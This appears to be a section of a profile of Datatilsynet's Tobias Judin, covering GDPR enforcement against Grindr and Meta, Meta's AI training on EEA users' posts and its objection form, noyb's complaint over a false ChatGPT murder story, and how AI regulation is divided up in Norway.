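Judin had discussed the wider problem in his guest lecture in Bergen in February 2023. According to the University of Bergen's announcement, the GDPR had raised data protection standards significantly in five years, but large social media platforms and the advertising industry had "seemingly done little to mitigate their intrusive data practices". Judin was to discuss why, what the authorities were doing about it, and whether two newer EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms), would help.

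The announcement contains the questions but not his answers, and no transcript has turned up. The Grindr case suggests two possible answers. A company can earn more from unlawful advertising than it is fined, as the agency had argued in 2021, and it can carry on for years before a decision becomes final. Grindr's appeal was still undecided at the time of the lecture, three years after the complaints.

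In July 2026 he criticised another way for companies to avoid a judgment, the secret settlement. A 15-year-old boy from Florida had sued Meta, claiming that its apps were addictive and caused depression and anxiety. The trial was to begin on 27 July, but the parties settled. *Slipper billig unna* ("Getting off lightly"), an article in the newspaper Klassekampen, reported that Judin found it disheartening that technology companies could avoid defending themselves in court this way (Nag, 2026). He thought it possible that the boy had been pressured into dropping the case.

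Judin presented the pressure only as a possibility, and there are other reasons to settle. A teenager may prefer a guaranteed sum now to years of appeals, or may not want to discuss his mental health in open court. Judin's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because a settlement leaves other users without a ruling on whether the apps cause harm. The Grindr case, by contrast, produced a public judgment that sets out the company's arguments and the court's answers, and Datatilsynet could build on the outcome when it fined Xandr.

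## Public statements on artificial intelligence

Judin's known remarks on artificial intelligence come from two interviews with the Norwegian news agency NTB, in April 2025 and November 2026. Both are about Meta, which trains AI models on what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Judin thinks a company should normally get people's consent before it uses their personal data this way, and he has pointed out large gaps in the objection form that Meta offers instead. He did not call the training illegal in either interview, though he had called Meta's advertising illegal in 2023.

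### Meta's plan and the pause

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train its large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on public content from adult users across the EEA. Meta notified users a few weeks before the training was due to start on 26 June, and anyone who did not want to take part had to object.

Many Norwegians tried to object to Meta's use of their content for AI training. Guro Skåltveit, a communications director at Datatilsynet, told NTB that people were boiling with anger and that many had told the agency they could not get through to the objection form, according to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet*. On 6 June the Norwegian Consumer Council filed a complaint with the agency, written by noyb, which sent similar complaints to authorities in other countries. In *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024), the Council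 argued that Meta had no valid legal basis and had deliberately made it hard to object. It considered the matter urgent because nobody can remove personal data from a model after training.

noyb hoped that some authority would use the emergency procedure, as Datatilsynet had done against Meta in 2023. The Consumer Council reported that Datatilsynet said it had the tools to stop Meta if the practice proved illegal. Two weeks later the agency lost one of those tools, when the Privacy Appeals Board ruled that it could not back an emergency ban with daily fines.

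By then Meta had agreed to wait. Norway's digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, called this wise and said it showed that Norwegian engagement had brought results, according to Inside Telecom's *Meta utsetter omstridt KI-praksis i Europa*. But in *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Ireland's Data Protection Commission says that Meta paused after the Commission raised concerns, and does not mention Norway in its account of the pause.

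Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training, which began on 27 May. Meta uses the data for products such as the Meta AI chatbot on WhatsApp and the Llama language models, according to Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). The data includes public posts, pictures and comments, and people's conversations with Meta's AI, as heise online's *Meta Platforms feeds its AI with data from European customers* reported. Meta does not use private posts or direct messages between users.

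### Judin's objections

Meta's April announcement about training AI models in Europe mentioned adult users in the 27 EU countries. Judin said Datatilsynet understood it to cover Norway and the rest of the EEA too, but that Meta had been a little unclear about this. He said in Digi.no's *Datatilsynet bekymret over Meta-trening av KI-modeller i Europa* that the agency had "some concerns" and was assessing with other authorities whether the training was lawful.

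Judin's main concern was that an objection covers only what the user has posted, not pictures of that user posted by others. He also asked what happens when an adult posts pictures of children. As far as he could tell, Meta would use them, even though it takes content only from adults' accounts. He thought it could be a problem that Meta trains on old posts as well as new ones.

He did not explain the last point, but it probably matters because Meta relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis, which requires a balancing test that considers what users could reasonably expect. Someone who posted holiday pictures in 2012 could hardly have expected them to be used to train a chatbot.

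The form does not cover what other people post about the person who objects. Suppose Anne fills it in and Meta stops using her posts. If her friend Per has not objected and posts a public picture of her at a party, Meta can still train on it because it belongs to his account. Deleting her own account would not help. Only Per can keep the picture out of the training data, by objecting himself or making the post private. Anne therefore depends on everyone who might post about her, and most of them will not know that she has objected.

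This is a serious weakness, because under the GDPR the right to object belongs to the person the data is about, whoever uploaded it. But it would be hard to fix, since Meta would probably have to use face recognition to find Anne in other people's pictures, which many people would like even less. Meta's filters may also remove much of what would identify her. The difficulty of fixing the problem is arguably a reason to ask for consent in the first place, though Per could not consent on Anne's behalf.

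Judin set out the legal principle more fully in the second interview, published by Digi.no on 1 November 2026. When NTB asked whether Meta could use ordinary people's content as it liked, he said no, because the law regulates the use of personal data. As a rule of thumb, a company needs people's voluntary consent before it trains AI on such data. If the data needs less protection, or the model will serve important purposes, letting people opt out may be enough. Meta thinks an opt-out is enough in its case, which Judin called controversial.

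The GDPR does not rank consent above legitimate interest, so Judin's rule of thumb describes how he expects the weighing of interests to come out in most cases. Meta could argue that his exceptions apply because posts anyone can read need less protection. But public posts can also reveal illness or show children, and a commercial chatbot is not obviously a weighty purpose. Judin did not say whether he thought the exceptions covered Meta.

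Judin was more definite about the objection form, which takes about a minute to fill in. Meta has said that it accepts every objection, with or without a reason. But Judin said it is "almost impossible" to be sure that Meta is not using your data, even if you object and delete both accounts. If the Consumer Council is right that nobody can remove data from a trained model, an objection made after reading the interview came 17 months too late for the training already done.

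Norwegian publishers have had more success than ordinary users. Shortly before the interview, the district court barred Meta from introducing new terms for business accounts until there is a final ruling on whether they are lawful. Several publishers had brought the case because they feared the terms would let Meta collect everything they publish, including articles behind paywalls.

### Meta's case and the official response

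Meta argues that it has a legitimate interest in developing AI, tells users what it is doing and lets them refuse. It also points out that Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already train AI on Europeans' data. That is weak evidence that the practice is lawful. Grindr also cited industry practice in its defence and lost. But Meta can fairly ask regulators to treat its competitors the same way.

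Meta also said that the EU had confirmed in 2024 that its approach was legal. It was probably referring to an opinion that the European Data Protection Board issued that December. The Irish authority had requested it in September, hoping for a common European position. According to Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training*, the opinion did not oppose training AI on personal data outright and accepted that legitimate interest could be a legal basis. This helped Meta a good deal, but "confirmed" is too strong because the Board gave only general criteria for the authorities to apply to each case.

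The European Data Protection Board had left the legal argument for AI training open, which helps explain why Judin sounded much more cautious than in 2023. At that time, the Board and the EU's Court of Justice had already rejected Meta's legal arguments for its advertising.

The Irish authority reviewed Meta's new plans, collected comments from the other authorities and made recommendations. In its statement of 21 May 2025 it listed what Meta had improved:

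- It had notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and given them more time.
- The objection form was easier to use and worked inside the apps.
- Meta had updated its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering what the models produce.
- It had also updated its risk assessments, including the one that weighs its own interest against users' rights.

The authority told Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025. Agence Europe's headline described all this as approval. The statement is more guarded, and includes a promise of further monitoring but no finding that the training is lawful. Of the listed improvements, only the filtering might address Judin's point about pictures posted by others.

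Two days later, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne went further. It refused a consumer association's request for an injunction and held that Meta's approach complied with both the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025), which found the ruling convincing. The ruling gives Meta good support but does not bind the authorities in Ireland or Norway.

noyb was unhappy with the authorities as well as with Meta. In *NOYB sends Meta a cease and desist letter over Ai optimization* it complained that many of them had merely told people to opt out, which made users responsible for a problem that Meta had created. The criticism partly fits Datatilsynet, which published a guide to the form, and Judin's second interview appeared in an article on how to object. But the agency had also sent comments to the social media companies through the Irish authority during 2025,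 according to Datatilsynet's annual report. Short of another emergency ban there was not much more it could do alone, and no record has turned up of an attempt at one.

### Where the complaint stands

Datatilsynet forwarded the Consumer Council's complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator, the lead authority for Meta, by 2 September 2024. According to noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the Irish regulator sent out a preliminary draft decision on 20 May 2025, a week before the training began, and noyb responded on 28 May. The case was still open when Judin gave his second interview, almost two and a half years after the complaint.

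The complainants' prospects do not look good. The Irish authority decided one of the parallel complaints on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists that case as lost without giving reasons, so the outcome may have depended on something particular to that complaint. If the Irish authority drafts a decision against the Norwegian complaint, Datatilsynet can still object to it.

### ChatGPT's false murder story

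The second AI complaint that noyb filed with Datatilsynet was about a model's output. A man from Trondheim had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He has never been charged with a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the rest easier to believe. He told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire" (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

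noyb filed the complaint on 20 March 2025. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is not. OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong. noyb treated the warning as an admission that the company could not meet the requirement, and asked Datatilsynet to order it to delete the answer and adjust the model, and to consider a fine. It conceded that a newer version of ChatGPT, which searches the web, might be less likely to repeat the story. Whether a company can ever make a language model accurate about every private person is a hard question, and "every reasonable step" may demand less than that.

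Much of noyb (2025) is about whether Norway could decide the case. OpenAI had opened an office in Dublin in September 2023, which would normally make Ireland the lead authority. noyb argued that the office was a formality because it had few staff, mostly in sales and customer support, and OpenAI made the real decisions about the model in San Francisco. It therefore directed the complaint only at the American company. If the argument had succeeded, Datatilsynet could have handled the case alone, as it did with Grindr.

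It did not succeed. A Norwegian had complained to the Norwegian authority about a false story set in Norway, but within about three months, by 30 June 2025, Ireland was the lead authority. In November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending. Judin's section can try to influence the outcome but cannot decide it. No comment by Judin on the complaint has turned up.

Acting alone would not have guaranteed a result either. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

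### Who handles AI in Norway

Judin has said little about AI beyond Meta's AI training. Searches found no remarks by him on ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, catastrophic risk or people losing control of AI systems. In August 2024, Datatilsynet published information about how X, formerly Twitter, trains AI on users' posts. DataGuidance's *Datatilysnet provides information on X's use of personal data for AI training* attributed the information to the agency. Nearly every Datatilsynet employee now works on AI in some way, so the agency's actions on AI cannot all be credited to Judin.

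The best-known part of that work is the agency's regulatory sandbox, where it advises selected organisations on developing new technology within privacy law and publishes what it learns. The sandbox started in autumn 2020 with a focus on responsible AI and now covers digital projects more generally, according to an evaluation prepared for Datatilsynet (2023). One full-time coordinator runs it with lawyers, technologists and others borrowed from the rest of the agency. In 2025 it finished two projects, one on protecting the biometric data people use to prove their identity online, and had eight under way at the end of the year. Judin's biography, *Tobias Judin*, does not list the sandbox among his duties.

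Norway is also setting up a separate sandbox under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The sandbox belongs to KI Norge, a new unit in Digdir, the agency whose cloud guidance Judin had criticised. Datatilsynet and Nkom, the communications authority, are partners. Datatilsynet is to join projects that use personal data and supervise that part of the work. Nkom coordinates enforcement of the Act in Norway, gives guidance on it and acts as the contact point for the EU. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), a letter of instructions from June 2025, sets out these roles. At the time, the ministry was aiming to put a bill before parliament in spring 2026. Judin is not known to have commented on the Act.

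Eirik Gulbrandsen and Sara Rossebø, from the agency's section for technology, security and inspections, have spoken for it on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. They told Rognsvåg (2026), in *Advarer om ukontrollert KI-bruk i kommunene*, that Datatilsynet had received 30 to 40 reports of uncontrolled use in a year. Some were about Read AI, an app that records and transcribes meetings and emails the result to everyone present. Those who click the link in the email become users and bring the app to their next meeting. Rossebø compared this spread to a virus. At the University of Oslo, an incident that began with 59 users revealed that about 17,000 staff and students could give unapproved suppliers access.

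These are mostly problems inside Norwegian workplaces, and Datatilsynet can deal with them itself. The companies that make the agents are often foreign, and the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission, again leads on several of the largest. On 4 December 2026 it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks in talks with global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models. Any Norwegian objections to those products will probably go through Judin's section.
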